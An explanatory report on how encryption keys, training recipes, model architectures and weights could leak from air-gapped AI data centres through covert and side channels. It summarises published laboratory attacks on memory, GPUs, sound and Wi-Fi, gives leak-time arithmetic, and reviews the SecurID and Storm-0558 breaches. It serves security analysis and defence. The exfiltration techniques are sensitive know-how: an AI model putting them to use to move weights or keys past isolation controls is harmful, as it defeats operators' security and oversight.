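# Leaking encryption keys and small secrets from isolated AI infrastructure

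## Air gaps, hidden channels and the size of a secret

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected computer system and outside networks. Armed forces, banks and operators of critical infrastructure use air gaps to protect highly sensitive systems, and recent proposals would similarly isolate the data centres that hold the most capable AI models. The most valuable file in such a data centre is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The weights take up gigabytes or terabytes, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without having paid to train it.

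Cutting the network connection removes the usual way of stealing a file that large. But the computers still draw power, give off heat and radio noise, and make sounds, and software inside them can vary some of these effects to send a message to a nearby receiver. Many of these channels are slow. At one bit per second, stealing the weights of a mid-sized model would take about 17,700 years, but stealing the encryption key that decrypts them would take only about four minutes.

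### What still crosses an air gap

The glossary of the US government's Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS, 2015) sets two conditions for an air gap. The two systems must have no physical connection, and data must move between them only by hand, under human control. An isolated system therefore still exchanges data with the outside world, because people carry in software updates on drives and carry results out. Under this definition, a data centre that only trains or stores models can have an air gap, but one that handles customers' queries over the internet cannot, however well guarded it is.

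*Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) divides an attack on an isolated network into three phases: getting malicious software in, collecting data, and getting the data out. Attackers have broken into such networks several times, mostly with infected USB drives. Guri considers getting the data out harder, because there is no wired or wireless connection to send it over. Guri lists encryption keys among the data attackers try to take.

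One answer to that problem is a covert channel, a path never meant for communication through which software or hardware inside a system deliberately sends data out. The idea predates concern about air gaps. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a manual for the US National Computer Security Center, traces it to a 1973 paper by the computer scientist Butler Lampson. The concern then was a single computer shared by people with different clearances. A program with access to secret files could vary its use of the processor or disk in a pattern that an uncleared program could observe. Across an air gap, the sender and receiver share only their physical surroundings, so the signal travels as radio waves, sound, light, heat or fluctuations in the power supply.

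A side channel is an unintended physical or timing effect of normal operation that lets an observer infer secrets without anyone sending them. The *side channel* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives execution time, power consumption and electromagnetic emanations as examples, and lists cryptographic keys among the usual targets.

An attacker who wants to use a covert channel must first get something malicious inside the system, but can then send any file, in any order, as often as necessary. Observing a side channel requires no break-in, but it reveals only what the hardware happens to leak. This is often information about a secret that the machine uses repeatedly, such as an encryption key.

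### Keys and ciphertext

Encryption turns readable data into ciphertext, which nobody can read without the key. The key is a short string of random bits. In the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher approved by the US government, the same key encrypts and decrypts. AES keys are at most 256 bits (32 bytes) long, whether they encrypt a one-page letter or a terabyte of model weights. Guessing a whole 256-bit key is infeasible because there are about 10^77 possibilities.

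Encryption therefore reduces the amount of data that needs close guarding. An operator who encrypts 70 gigabytes of weights can worry less about who copies the ciphertext and concentrate on protecting the 32-byte key. But anyone who has the ciphertext then needs only that key to recover all the weights.

The operator also cannot simply lock the key away. Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference that running a model requires direct access to the weight values. With ordinary methods, a machine in the facility therefore needs the key to decrypt the weights before the model can run. Gligor noticed the same weakness in 1993: an operator may encrypt keys in storage, but the software that uses them needs them unencrypted.

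### How long a leak takes

The arithmetic is simple division:

t = S / (r × c)

Here t is the time in seconds, S is the size of the secret in bits, r is the bit rate (the number of bits the channel delivers per second), and c is the fraction of those bits that carry the message. The remaining bits are for error correction, which lets the receiver detect and repair damage. The useful bit rate is r × c, so if half the bits are used for error correction, every transmission takes twice as long as it would without it. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a 1992 paper from the research institute SRI, notes that reliable signalling through a noisy covert channel needs error correction.

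The table shows how long it takes to leak three secrets at two useful bit rates. The recipe is a description, assumed to be about 3,000 words long, of how a developer trained a model. The weights are for a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each.

| Secret | Size in bits | At 1 bit per second | At 5 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key, 256 bits | 256 | about 4 minutes | 0.05 seconds |
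| Training recipe, 20 kilobytes | 160,000 | about 44 hours | 32 seconds |
| Model weights, 70 gigabytes | 560 billion | about 17,700 years | about 3.5 years |

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the computer security criteria that the US Defense Department adopted as a standard in 1985, sets one bit per second as the level below which a covert channel is acceptable in most environments. It classes anything above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the day ran at about that speed. The figure of five kilobits per second comes from *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for checking compliance with future AI treaties. (Its title uses "side channel" for covert channels as well.) By the proposal's estimate, leaking a 70-billion-parameter model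 at that rate would take over three years.

The bottom row is reassuring only if the transmission rate is low. Measured rates vary enormously with equipment and distance, and MIRI cites a laboratory channel that reached 300 kilobits per second at very close range, using only standard computer memory as the transmitter. At that speed, 70 gigabytes would take about 22 days and a terabyte would take most of a year.

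### One limit does not fit every secret

The Defense Department's threshold would have allowed, in most environments, a channel that leaks a modern key in about four minutes, as the top row of the table shows. Gligor recognized this problem and illustrated it with two worked examples.

In one example, a computer processes satellite pictures of farm crops, up to 10,000 frames of about two million bits each, and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" mark. Each frame takes some 200 seconds to leak, so a spy who runs the channel for an hour gets 18 frames, less than 0.2 per cent of the archive, and runs a serious risk that someone reviewing the logs will notice. Gligor calls the threat negligible. The other example is a system that generates 64-bit encryption keys, each valid for one eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, a tenth of the official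 limit, leaks a key in under 11 minutes and leaves it exposed for most of its life. Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second for that system, so that the key expires before it has fully leaked. Keys are longer now, which helps a little. By the same reasoning, a 256-bit key with an eight-hour life needs a limit just under 0.009 bits per second.

Gligor concluded that the official numbers had no particular justification and that each site had to set its own based on what it was protecting. Following that advice is still mostly optional. NIST's current catalogue of security controls has an entry on covert channels, reproduced on CSF Tools' *SC-31* page, that calls for an organisation to look for possible channels and estimate their maximum bit rate. NIST doesn't include the entry in any of its default baselines, not even the one for high-impact systems.

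A year after Gligor's manual, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) went further in *Covert Channels*, arguing that bit rate is the wrong measure for short secrets. The standard measure is capacity, the highest rate at which a channel can carry data reliably over an indefinitely long time. Moskowitz and Kang, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, describe a channel that sends 100 bits perfectly in its first moment and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is zero when averaged over an endless run, even though it has leaked 100 bits.

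They propose a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. The designer of a system states how long a message it may leak (n bits), in how much time, and with what accuracy. This adds little for a bulk file but matters for a key, since a burst lasting a few minutes a year can be enough to leak one and would barely change the average leak rate. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* calls a system fixed-source if its security fails once a small, fixed amount of information gets out, and continuous-source if it fails only when information flows out at a high enough sustained rate. A facility that holds encrypted weights is hard to protect largely because it is both, with a small key and a large set of weights to keep secret.

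### Why a key suits a poor channel

A key is easier to leak than most data because it is short and because it stays the same until somebody changes it, so the sender can transmit it repeatedly. Suppose a channel garbles one bit in ten. If the sender transmits a 256-bit key nine times and the receiver takes a majority vote on each bit, the expected number of wrong bits falls from about 26 to well under one. At one bit per second, the nine copies take 38 minutes.

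A thief who holds the ciphertext can fix a few leftover errors by trying candidate keys until one decrypts it into sensible data. If 20 of the 256 bits never arrived, about a million candidates remain (2^20), and an ordinary computer can test them in seconds. Errors in unknown places take somewhat more work. With three wrong bits anywhere in the key, the thief has about 2.8 million combinations to try. Most of the key still has to get through, because each further missing bit doubles the work. Forty missing bits mean about a trillion trials, and 80 would take a machine testing a billion keys a second 38 million years. Without any ciphertext, the thief cannot test guesses and needs an error-free copy of the key.

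A training recipe, the combination of methods, settings and data choices behind a model, can tolerate some damage, because an engineer who receives a description with missing words can often fill them in. The sender can also paraphrase the text or cut it to its main idea. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a few sentences can convey some techniques, and that many of the most valuable have no natural "size defense". A recipe is harder to check than a key, however, because a wrong setting may show up only after a costly training run, whereas a wrong key fails at once.

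Model weights are especially hard to steal through a slow channel because the file is large and the thief needs nearly all of it. Gligor's spy with 18 satellite frames has 18 usable pictures. At five kilobits per second, a week's transfer yields about 380 megabytes of a 70-gigabyte model, roughly half a per cent, which will not run because each layer works on the output of the layer before it. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight would halve the file, with some loss of quality, but the transfer would still have to run for 1.8 years without interruption or discovery.

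### What a small secret opens

Two secrets of 32 bytes can differ completely in what a thief gains from them.

If a copy of the encrypted weights is already outside, perhaps in a stolen backup or on a storage server in another building, a leaked decryption key completes the theft, and the operator cannot undo it. Re-encrypting the weights under a new key doesn't help, because the old key still decrypts the old copy. If no ciphertext has left the building, the 32-byte key is of no immediate use, and the thief is back at the bottom row of the table. The damage from a leaked key therefore depends heavily on how the operator stores and moves encrypted files, which may have nothing to do with the air gap.

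A stolen credential, such as a password or a login token, is useful only to a thief who can reach a system that accepts it. Suppose malicious software in an isolated hall leaks the administrator's password for a storage server in the same hall. The thief outside has no network over which to enter it. A hidden channel that only carries data outward does not help, and an inward route good enough for a login session would already be a breach of the air gap. The malicious software is already inside and may not need anyone else to have the password. To use the password, the thief needs an employee willing to type it, a maintenance laptop that someone connects to the server, or a system elsewhere that accepts the same credential. The operator can also cancel the credential if somebody notices the leak in time.

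A training recipe is one kind of algorithmic insight, meaning a technique or piece of design knowledge that materially improves AI systems. Anyone who learns it can apply it on their own machines without accessing the facility again. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rate certain insights as strategically more valuable than any single model because they can improve one generation of models after another. An insight doesn't give the thief a working model at once, as stolen weights do. To use it, the thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers, or a buyer who has them. The operator cannot cancel a stolen recipe, which loses its value only when others discover the same thing or something better replaces it.

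### Slowing a leak and stopping it

Moskowitz and Kang doubted that anyone could ever remove covert channels entirely from practical high-security systems. Their reason was that such systems need to pass signals between their secret and less secret parts, if only to confirm that a message has arrived, and a malicious program can vary the timing of the confirmation. That argument applies less to a machine with no connection at all. For physical channels there is a separate reason, which follows from the Shannon–Hartley theorem, the formula that MIRI uses for the greatest possible bit rate of a noisy channel:

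C = B × log₂(1 + signal/noise)

C is the capacity in bits per second and B is the width of the frequency band in hertz. Shielding lowers C by weakening the signal, and jamming lowers it by raising the noise. To limit a band one gigahertz wide to one kilobit per second, the defender has to keep the signal below a millionth of the noise. MIRI notes that some existing shielded enclosures weaken radio signals by far more than a factor of a million, though an enclosure for AI hardware also has to let in power, cooling and optical cables.

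But C reaches zero only when the signal does. When the signal is already this faint, the rate falls in proportion to it, so a signal a thousand times weaker makes the channel a thousand times slower. Slowing the five-kilobit channel from the table by that factor raises the time to leak the weights from 3.5 years to about 3,500, which puts them out of reach, but it raises the time to leak the key only from a twentieth of a second to 51 seconds.

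Some designers accept that a little data may leak and try to limit the amount. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI data centres that must withstand the most capable states, includes a bandwidth cap, a hardware limit on how much data may leave a protected zone in a given time. A cap chosen to keep model weights in can still let out a key, a password or a page of notes. An operator may therefore be fairly sure that the weights will not leave the zone as a file, but an attacker could still obtain them by copying the encrypted weights from somewhere else and leaking the 32-byte key from inside.

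## Laboratory experiments that leaked keys and model designs

Researchers have built many covert channels in the laboratory and measured how fast they transmit data. Many come from Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. Since 2014, the group has made isolated computers transmit through parts not designed as transmitters, such as memory chips, cooling fans and screen cables. Other researchers have recovered keys and the designs of AI models without putting any software on the target. Nearly all of this work used single desktop or laptop computers in ordinary rooms, so the results may not apply directly to a hall full of AI servers.

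### Keys sent by malicious software

Guri's experiments all assume that malicious software is already running on the isolated computer and has read the key. They measure only how quickly the software can then send the key out.

Computer memory gives off faint radio noise whenever the processor reads or writes it, so a program that controls its own use of memory also controls some of the noise. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) used this effect to send data from three desktop PCs to a radio receiver up to seven metres away. At 100 bits per second, the receiver made no errors at any distance tested. At 1,000 bits per second, the range shrank to three metres, where 2 to 4 per cent of the bits arrived wrong. At 5,000 bits per second and above, the error rate was mostly above 5 per cent.

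Guri's main cryptographic example is a 4,096-bit key for RSA, a cipher that uses one key to encrypt and a different, secret one to decrypt. The secret key takes about 41 seconds to leak at the slow speed and four seconds at the fast one. These times leave out error correction, and a key sent three metres at the fast speed would arrive with roughly 80 to 160 wrong bits. A 256-bit key of the kind that encrypts model weights takes only a quarter of a second to send at 1,000 bits per second, and five copies take 1.3 seconds. If the errors are independent, a majority vote across the five copies leaves an average of 0.15 wrong bits in the key, even at a 4 per cent error rate.

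*SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025) used sound instead. The infected computer plays tones too high for most adults to hear, and a smartwatch worn by someone sitting nearby picks them up at 5 to 50 bits per second. Guri doesn't say how long a key takes to send, but a 256-bit key would take about 51 seconds at the lowest rate and five seconds at the highest, plus time for the markers and checksums around each piece of the message. This attack requires more than the radio one, because the attacker must infect the watch as well as the computer, and the computer must have a speaker.

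With a laptop as the sender, the slowest signal arrived without errors at every distance up to nine metres. The results at 50 bits per second were erratic, with 12.5 per cent of the bits wrong at six metres, none at seven, all of them at eight and none again at nine. Guri suggests that echoes may have helped at nine metres. Every error rate in the tables is a multiple of one twenty-fourth, which suggests that the test messages were only about 24 bits long. Even a channel that garbles 4 per cent of its bits would carry a message that short without errors more than a third of the time. Guri puts the useful range of a laptop below six metres. The wearer's torso can also cut the signal to less than a thousandth if it is between the speaker and the watch.

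An earlier paper, *BeatCoin* (Guri, 2018), compared several channels for leaking the private key of a Bitcoin wallet, a 256-bit number that lets anyone who has it spend the coins. Some owners keep the key on a computer that never goes online. Guri estimated that radio signals from the screen cable could carry the key to a phone a few metres away in under a second. Signals in the mobile-phone bands would take about five minutes, fluctuations in the mains supply 30 seconds to five minutes, and fan noise 17 to 33 minutes. The mains channel also requires access to the building's electrical panel. Guri demonstrated the theft with a radio channel and a sound channel, but most of the transfer times are estimates based on the bit rates of earlier experiments, and the comparison doesn't include error rates.

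The fastest route on Guri's list is an ordinary USB stick, which can take the key in under a hundredth of a second. To make a payment, the owner of an offline wallet typically carries a file to the isolated computer, signs it there and carries it back. Malicious software can come in on the stick and copy the key onto it. Moving files by hand therefore creates a much faster channel than any of the exotic ones, and the operator has to inspect what goes out as well as what comes in.

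Graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. *Turning GPU into an FM Radio* (Xiao, Feng and Han, 2026) showed that software can also use a GPU as a transmitter. The software varied the GPU's workload, which changed the magnetic field around its power cable. A sensor up to 35 centimetres away read the changes at 133 bits per second, with fewer than 1.2 per cent of bits wrong. The signal passed through a wall and out of a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. A 256-bit key would take about two seconds to send and arrive with up to three wrong bits, few enough for a thief with the ciphertext to correct by trial and error. The software also changed the GPU's radio emissions, which a directional antenna could read from 14 metres away, but a metal enclosure blocks those.

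The table compares these channels. The key times are for one copy of a 256-bit key without error correction.

| Channel | Bits per second | Greatest distance | Bits wrong | Time for the key | Needed besides malicious software on the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from memory, slow | 100 | 7 m | none | 2.6 s | Radio receiver |
| Radio from memory, fast | 1,000 | 3 m | 2–4% | 0.26 s | Radio receiver |
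| Radio from screen cable | 100–480 | a few metres | not given | 0.5–2.6 s | Phone with FM radio |
| Ultrasound from a laptop | 5 | 9 m | none, in short tests | 51 s | Speaker and infected watch |
| Magnetic field of a GPU | 133 | 35 cm | under 1.2% | 1.9 s | Magnetic sensor |
| Radio from a GPU | 133 | 14 m | under 0.7% | 1.9 s | Directional antenna |

Papers of this kind tend to describe channels that worked. *SPECTER* (2026), a Korea University study of a channel that manipulates the power supply to USB devices, also reports combinations of computer and device from which nothing could be received. The channel's signals can interrupt the attached device or trigger notifications on the screen, so an alert user might notice them. Success on three PCs is good evidence that a channel exists, but weaker evidence that it will work on a machine the attacker has never tested.

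### A key recovered by listening

In *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis* (2014), Genkin, Shamir and Tromer recovered a complete 4,096-bit RSA key from a laptop within an hour by recording the sound it made while decrypting messages. A phone beside the laptop was good enough, and a more sensitive microphone worked from ten metres. The attack used a side channel rather than a covert channel, so it needed no malicious software on the laptop.

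The sound is a faint, high-pitched whine from the circuit that powers the processor, where some components vibrate as the processor's demand for power changes. A processor performs billions of operations per second, too many for a microphone to pick out individually, so the researchers chose the messages that the laptop had to decrypt. Each message made the decryption produce one sound if a particular bit of the key was 0 and a different sound if it was 1, and the difference lasted for hundreds of milliseconds. They worked through the key bit by bit, choosing each message based on the bits they already had. They needed to extract at most 2,048 bits this way, and could stop after half of those and calculate the rest. If the attack takes the full hour, it leaks 0.3 to 0.6 bits per second, which is below the Defense Department's threshold of one bit per second.

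The attacker still needed a way to get messages to the laptop. The researchers used an email plug-in that automatically decrypted incoming mail with GnuPG, a free encryption program, so the attacker could send the messages by email. An air gap removes that route, and carrying in a batch of messages on a USB stick would not replace it, because the attacker has to hear the result of one message before writing the next. This type of side channel is therefore more dangerous to a machine that answers requests from outside than to one that only works on its operator's own files.

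The attack also depended on the details of one program, GnuPG, whose developers released a corrected version on the day the results came out. On a question-and-answer page about the work, Genkin, Shamir and Tromer (2013) say that whether other encryption software is vulnerable is an open research question, but that programs which randomise each message before decrypting it are probably safer. They recovered full keys on only some of the machines they tried, and older laptops tended to be louder. But the same group later obtained keys in seconds by measuring a laptop's electrical potential or picking up its radio emissions, so a fix for one program and one kind of signal doesn't rule out other attacks.

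### Model designs read from radio emissions

An AI model's architecture is the number, type and size of its layers. In 2026 several news outlets reported that a team led from KAIST, a university in South Korea, could read a model's architecture through a wall. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* described equipment that fits in a 20-litre backpack and an accuracy of up to 97.6 per cent. These reports were based on *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026). All three researchers behind the GPU transmitter also worked on this study, in which the team only listened for signals.

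Different types of neural network layer use a GPU's memory differently, which changes the strength of the radio noise the GPU constantly gives off. Researchers recorded this noise while GPUs ran models, and trained a neural network to turn a recording into a list of layers. They built 2,820 random architectures, using 2,560 for training and 260 for testing. A recording took 0.12 seconds on average. The system recovered the number and type of layers, and settings such as filter size or the number of attention heads, which are parallel units inside one type of layer. It did not recover the weights, training data or source code.

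The 97.6 per cent in the press reports measures only the share of moments in a recording for which the system named the right type of layer, averaged over five GPUs. Layers that run for a long time therefore count for more than short ones. Xiao and colleagues also counted the corrections needed to make the system's list of layers match the true one. The number averaged 14 per cent of the true list's length, and was 20 per cent for ResNet-101, a deep image-recognition model. The system got the layers' settings right 94 per cent of the time.

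Accuracy also fell with distance. In tests on one GPU, the system identified the right type of layer about 87 per cent of the time at five metres and 42 per cent at seven. The team considers six metres the practical limit, although a dish antenna worked from over ten metres in a preliminary trial. Walls made little difference, with the score dropping from 97.1 to 96.1 per cent behind concrete. Unfamiliar hardware lowered the score more, to an average of 70.5 per cent when the team trained the system on one generation of GPUs and tested it on another. A busy Wi-Fi access point a metre from the computer lowered the score by almost nine percentage points, but at two metres it had little effect.

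An architecture is a small secret. Popular Science cites the team's estimate that a network of 100 layers, with only five types to choose from, has about 10^70 possible layouts. Identifying one of them takes about 232 bits, slightly fewer than an encryption key has. The settings of each layer add more, but any of the channels in the table above could still easily carry the whole description.

The value of a stolen architecture depends on the model. Xiao and colleagues used their reconstructions to build imitations of image classifiers, then made images that fooled the imitations and tried them on the originals. These images fooled the originals about 20 percentage points more often than images made with a mixture of standard architectures. For a large language model, the architecture is only one part of the training recipe, and a thief would still lack the data and the training methods. The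 system reconstructed variants of BERT, a small language model from 2018, but for larger language models the team only showed that the layers leave visible traces in the signal. Large models also usually run on several GPUs, each with its own emissions, and the team left that case to future work.

### Weights small enough to leak

Many useful models have weights that take up megabytes rather than gigabytes. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025), Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues leaked the complete weights of several such models from a wireless device. They used a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit that a chip's designer or manufacturer adds before delivery. The circuit hides one byte of the weights in the opening signal of every Wi-Fi packet the device sends. The intended recipient notices nothing, and a special receiver within Wi-Fi range collects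 the bytes.

The hidden channel carries about 3,100 bytes per second when the Wi-Fi connection is busy. The next table gives the time to leak each model once at that speed and at 1,000 bits per second, the speed used for Guri's memory radio. The memory radio times and the last row, which covers the 70-billion-parameter language model from the previous section, are calculations.

| Model | Size | Wi-Fi implant | Memory radio |
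|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, compressed (reads handwritten digits) | 61 kilobytes | 20 seconds | 8 minutes |
| YOLO11n (finds objects in pictures) | 10.5 megabytes | 56 minutes | 23 hours |
| MobileNetV3-Large (classifies pictures) | 21.9 megabytes | 1 hour 58 minutes | 2 days |
| Language model, 70 billion parameters | 70 gigabytes | 261 days | about 18 years |

Whether the weights are too big to leak therefore depends as much on the model as on the channel. A facility that holds frontier models may also hold small ones worth stealing. Developers who adapt a published model sometimes store only their changes, in a file of tens of megabytes, and a thief can download the rest. Even a channel of 1,000 bits per second could leak a file of that size in days.

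Errors do more harm to weights than to a text, and sometimes more than to a key. MobileNetV3-Large began to lose accuracy when fewer than one bit in ten million was wrong, or fewer than 18 bits in the whole file. Computers use a few of the bits in a decimal number to set its scale, so an error in one of those can make a weight enormously larger or smaller. The compressed digit reader stores its weights as small whole numbers and tolerated thousands of times more errors. Barbaza and colleagues could copy every model accurately in one pass when the signal was strong, but with a weaker signal they needed up to nine passes and a majority vote, which would increase the time for MobileNetV3-Large from two hours to nearly 18.

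The experiment covers only part of the attack. The circuit board was too small to hold an AI accelerator alongside the implant, so the team supplied the weights from outside, and nobody has yet shown the implant reading them from a chip that is running the model. The attacker must also know the architecture in advance and have an accomplice at the company that designs or makes the chip. The device had a working Wi-Fi connection, so it was not air-gapped, and that connection is the main reason the channel was so fast. The result is most relevant to phones, cameras and other devices that run a model outside its developer's buildings.

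### From a desk to a data centre

None of these experiments took place in a working data centre. Some differences between a data centre and a laboratory favour the defender and others favour the attacker, and nobody has published measurements for several of them.

Every attack described here needs a nearby receiver. It must be within 35 centimetres for the magnetic signal, a few metres for most of the others and 14 metres for the best radio link. In an office, the victim's own phone or watch can be the receiver. A data centre has few people in it, and the operator can forbid them to bring in electronics. If it does, the attacker needs a corrupt technician, a device hidden in delivered equipment or a place to stand just outside the wall. Genkin and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, putting a microphone inside a server and renting space for it in a data centre that houses many customers'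 machines. That wouldn't work against an AI developer that has a building to itself. Once a receiver is in place, getting the key out is easy, because the key is only 32 bytes and fits on any storage device a person can carry.

The biggest unknown is how much neighbouring machines would interfere. If 1,000 identical servers, all equally far from the receiver, were using their memory heavily while one of them tried to send a key, the signal would be about a thousandth as strong as the noise. In Guri's test at three metres, it was about 160 times stronger than the noise. By the Shannon–Hartley formula, the channel's capacity would fall by a factor of about 5,000. If the actual bit rate fell in proportion, 1,000 bits per second would become 0.2, and a 256-bit key would take 22 minutes to send instead of a quarter of a second. The 70-gigabyte model would take about 90,000 years. These assumptions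 are crude. A receiver beside the infected server would pick up that server's signal much better than the others', while a distant receiver might never recognise such a weak signal.

Heavy use of the infected machine can also interfere with the signal. Guri found that the memory radio still worked from inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares its hardware with others, with error rates below 1 per cent. But he warns that a large workload elsewhere on the same hardware could interrupt the signal. AI servers are expensive and their owners try to keep them busy, so malicious software might have to wait for a quiet period, such as maintenance or a restart, though a few minutes would be enough to send a key.

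Interference from other machines is probably a worse problem for an attacker who only listens, because no sender inside can wait for a good moment or repeat a message. Xiao and colleagues propose, as one defence, running dummy models on the same GPU to hide the real one, though this slows the service. A data centre running many different jobs may already have some of that protection. But the machines in a large AI cluster are often identical, so an attacker who buys one of the same type can train on exactly the right hardware. And if thousands of GPUs run the same layers at the same moments, their emissions might reinforce one another. Both GPU studies used consumer graphics cards, so they don't show how strongly the accelerators in AI servers radiate, or how much of that radiation escapes a metal server case.

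Sound is less promising for an attacker than it was in the laboratory. Servers usually have no speakers, so Guri's smartwatch attack would not work on them as he built it. Genkin and colleagues could filter out the noise of ordinary computer fans because the whine they recorded was mostly above 10 kilohertz, higher than the fan noise. They tested many laptops and several desktops but no racks of servers, and it is uncertain whether the filtering would work among rows of racks with thousands of fast fans.

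Shielding stops only some of these signals. Guri found that copper foil blocked the radio signal from memory, but considers such enclosures too costly for wide use. Cost matters less for a building that holds billions of dollars' worth of AI hardware. However, the magnetic signal from a GPU passed through a Faraday cage, and Genkin and colleagues recorded a laptop's sound through a metal ventilation mesh made to block radio waves. Covering the mesh with cardboard muffled the sound, but a hall full of hot machines needs its vents open. The magnetic signal fades within half a metre, so a guarded strip around the enclosure would keep attackers out of range. Sound in the air ducts and fluctuations on the power cables would need separate measures.

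A covert channel can leak only what its sender can read, and the Ben-Gurion experiments assume that the malicious software already has the key. However, *BeatCoin* describes how some Bitcoin owners use a hardware wallet, a small device that signs payments internally and never gives the private key to the computer. Malicious software on the computer then has no key to send unless it finds a flaw in the device. Guri notes that researchers have found such flaws.

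## Two breaches in which a small secret opened systems elsewhere: SecurID and Storm-0558

Laboratory experiments end when the key reaches the receiver. A thief's options after that depend on which systems accept the key, and two breaches on ordinary networks give some evidence of what can follow. In 2011 intruders stole data about SecurID, the American security company RSA's login product, and within three months someone used information from the theft against the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a single stolen key to read email at the US State and Commerce Departments. Neither case is known to have involved a covert channel. RSA's data left over the internet, and Microsoft does not know how its key got out.

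### How a SecurID token works

A SecurID token is a key fob that displays a new six-digit code about once a minute. An employee logging in to a company network types the code as well as a password. The factory writes a random 128-bit number, called a seed, into each token, and the login server has a copy. The token and the server each apply the same function to the seed and the current time, so they get the same code without communicating.

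Anyone else who has the seed can calculate the codes. A thief also needs the victim's password and has to know which token the victim carries. Computerwoche's *Is it time for RSA to open up about SecurID hack?* describes identifying the token as the hard part, since RSA had shipped about 40 million. This may be easier than it sounds, because there are only a million six-digit codes, and a thief who has all the seeds and sees one code in use can rule out all but about 40 tokens.

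RSA kept copies of the seeds after shipping the tokens. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2021 that the copies were on a server in RSA's manufacturing network, which executives described as air-gapped. But a former RSA analyst told him that a firewall let one machine on the company's internet-connected network reach the server, and that this machine collected seeds every 15 minutes for RSA to put on CDs for customers. By the CNSS definition, this was not an air gap, because the seeds crossed a network connection.

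### What the thieves took from RSA

Two former RSA executives, Sam Curry and Dave Castignola, described the breach ten years later in *RSA Breach*, a two-part Malicious Life podcast. The intruders got in with an infected spreadsheet that appeared to come from a recruitment partner. On Monday 14 March 2011, an employee noticed an odd stream of outgoing data and shut down production, but about half of a file had already left the network. Castignola said that the file held secret SecurID material in an encrypted container, and that RSA did not know whether the thieves also had the key.

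RSA therefore caught the theft while it was happening, although the intruders had already been in the network for some time. RSA needed almost three days to work out what they had taken, and it announced the breach on 17 March. In the announcement, which Krebs on Security (2011) quoted, RSA warned that attackers could use the stolen information to weaken SecurID as part of a broader attack, but it did not tell customers to stop using their tokens.

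The stolen seeds, if the thieves could read them, still worked because a seed lasts as long as its token. A customer can change a password in a minute, but replacing a seed means giving the employee a new fob. In late May, after press reports of an attack on Lockheed Martin, the Columbia University blog post *RSA Breach Fallout?* (2011) criticised RSA for telling customers so little about what it had lost. RSA confirmed on 2 June that the attackers had used information from the March theft. ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011) described an offer to replace tokens for customers protecting intellectual property and corporate networks, while AFP's *RSA Security offers to replace SecurID tokens* (2011) cited an interview in which RSA's chairman extended it to nearly every customer. This came almost 12 weeks after the first announcement.

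The attack on Lockheed Martin seems to have failed. In *Written Testimony* to the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives, RSA's chairman, Art Coviello (2011), said he knew of one organisation where the stolen information had been a factor in an attack, and that the organisation had reported that the attack failed. The security company Sophos mentioned two other defence contractors, L-3 and Northrop Grumman, but RSA never confirmed a second case.

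RSA's parent company, EMC, spent $66 million on the aftermath, which according to Infosecurity Magazine covered investigating the attack, strengthening RSA's systems and helping customers. The total comes to $1.65 for each of the 40 million tokens, so RSA probably replaced only some of them. EMC (2011) expected the charge to reduce a yearly profit of more than $2.4 billion by about $56 million. These figures leave out customers' own spending. They may also understate the disruption inside RSA, where Curry recalled that half of the 2,400 staff had dropped their normal work within a week.

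### Did anyone open the container?

Curry now thinks RSA's response was unnecessary. Five weeks after the first attack, intruders tried again and failed because RSA's network was still shut down. In October 2011 RSA found evidence that they had probably come back for the container's key, which meant they had not got it the first time. Curry told Malicious Life that the breach was "probably a non-event" and that RSA chose not to announce this, to spare customers another round of publicity.

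That is hard to reconcile with RSA's letter of June 2011. If the thieves couldn't open the container in March and failed to get the key in April, it is unclear what they used against Lockheed Martin in May. They may have taken something else, such as customer records, but RSA has not said so. Curry also described two groups of intruders, one of which had hacked the other, so evidence that one group lacked the key doesn't prove that the other lacked it too. The letter is probably the better evidence, because RSA wrote it at the time and against its commercial interests, whereas Curry's account is a recollection that flatters the company. But Coviello was more cautious in his testimony, also from October, than RSA had been in the letter. He said only that the link "has been indicated".

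Either way, RSA had to act as if the key had been stolen. An operator will be in a similar position if it finds that someone has copied its encrypted model weights and it cannot rule out a leak of the decryption key.

### How one Microsoft key opened government mailboxes

When someone signs in to a Microsoft account, Microsoft's identity system checks who they are and issues a login token, a short piece of data that names the user, signed with a secret signing key. The mail servers check the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to create signatures. If the signature is valid, the server opens the mailbox without asking for a password. Anyone who holds the signing key can therefore create a login token for any account the key covers.

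The key that Storm-0558 obtained dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that it opened government mailboxes because of a separate mistake. In 2018 Microsoft began publishing the public keys for consumer and business accounts in one place. It gave developers code that checked whether a signature was genuine but not whether the key was the right kind for the account. The mail system's developers switched to the combined list in 2022 and assumed that the code checked both. From then on, business and government mailboxes accepted tokens signed with a consumer key. If the group stole the key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, the key began to work on those mailboxes only after the theft.

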